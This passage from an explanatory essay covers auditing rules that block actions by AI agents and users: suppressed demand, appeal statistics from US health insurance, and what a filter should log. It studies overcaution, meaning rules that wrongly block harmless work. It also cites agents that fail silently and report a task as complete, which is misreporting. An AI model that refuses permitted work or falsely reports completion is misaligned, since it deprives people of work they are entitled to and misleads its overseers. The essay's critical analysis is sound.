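Adding up the gains from lifting each rule separately can also overstate the total. In the earlier corridor example with both routes blocked, reopening both routes helps the agent no more than reopening the corridor alone, because the agent needs only one route.

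The team also has to remove the rule from the agent's instructions and stored lessons and, if the agent was trained under the rule, give it time to adapt. Otherwise the test may show no gain even if the rule hurts the agent's performance.

Checking a rule against old records is much easier than running new tasks, but less informative. Stripe lets businesses test a fraud rule on past payments. It warns in its documentation that rules for allowing payments are harder to evaluate, because nobody knows which of the blocked payments would have proved fraudulent. The business has to review the matching payments and judge for itself.

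### When people stop asking

Any audit that starts from a log of blocks misses the actions that nobody proposes any more. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 harmless requests in its first month, and each month half of the people it affects stop making them. After six months, it blocks only about 16 requests a month. This 98% drop makes the problem look nearly solved, even though the rule is as wrong as it was at the start. A random sample of the latest blocks would contain hardly any from this rule.

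Agents can give up in ways that are even harder to notice. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand, whereas an autonomous agent may fail silently and report that the task is complete. For example, if a security agent can't get help analysing a malicious program, its owner might believe the system is safe.

New users can reveal this suppressed demand because they haven't yet learned what the filter blocks. If they request an upload twice a week on average, and users with six months' experience request one every ten weeks, the rule has probably discouraged the experienced users. They might also have found a better way to do the job, so the team should ask some of them. For an agent, the team can start a fresh copy without stored lessons and give it tasks that need the blocked action. If records exist, the team can also compare how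 often the agent proposed the action before and after the rule took effect.

### Why complaints undercount mistakes

Complaints take a team almost no effort to collect, but most people don't complain. American health insurance has unusually good figures on this because insurers have to report how often customers appeal. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the government's health plan for older people, refused all or part of 4.1 million requests to approve treatment. The health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of these refusals were appealed, and that 80.7% of the appeals were at least partly successful.

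A company that counted only successful appeals would conclude that about 9% of its refusals were wrong. If unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be 81%. As with account bans, the company can't tell from the appeals where the true rate falls between those figures.

The gap can be even wider. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy through a government website. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and customers appealed about 263,000, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. They therefore reversed only about 0.1% of all denials on appeal, but if the other denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 34% of all denials would be wrong. These denials came after treatment, and many were for administrative reasons, so the figures for the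 two kinds of insurance aren't directly comparable.

Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of insured adults were unsure whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. A user whose chatbot refuses one question has much less at stake than a patient who can't get treatment, and may see no way to object. Even people whose accounts Anthropic banned seldom appealed.

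Complaints are still useful for finding specific mistakes. If ten people complain about the same blocked command, an engineer may find the bad rule within a day. But agents may have no way to complain.

### What the filter must record

None of these checks is possible if the filter keeps only a list of forbidden actions. For every payment, Manapat's system logs an identifier, the risk score, the probability of letting the payment through, what the model alone would have decided and what the system did. A filter that removes actions for a long time needs more than that:

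| Record | Use in a later review |
|---|---|
| The exact action and the situation in which the agent proposed it | Judging the action again, or repeating it in a disposable copy |
| Every rule that matched, with the score, threshold and filter version | Counting mistakes for each rule and finding rules that overlap |
| The reason for the removal and the number of trials behind it | Separating dangerous actions from merely useless ones, and strong evidence from weak |
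| The probability of choosing the block for review or release | Weighting the results correctly |
| What the agent or user did next | Estimating the cost and finding outcomes of work done by hand |
| How often the agent proposed the action before the removal | Detecting suppressed demand |
| Who can restore the action, how, and the date of the next review | Making sure that somebody reconsiders it |

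The filter has to save most of this at the time of the block. A team can't later work out what probability a sampling program used, or rerun a classifier that its developers replaced without keeping a copy.

Blocked requests may contain passwords, medical details or dangerous instructions, so keeping all of them is risky. A team could keep the full text of a random sample from each rule, with tightly restricted access, and only counts of the rest. It should keep the sample at least until the review date, because a reviewer can't tell from counts alone whether a rule was right to block something.
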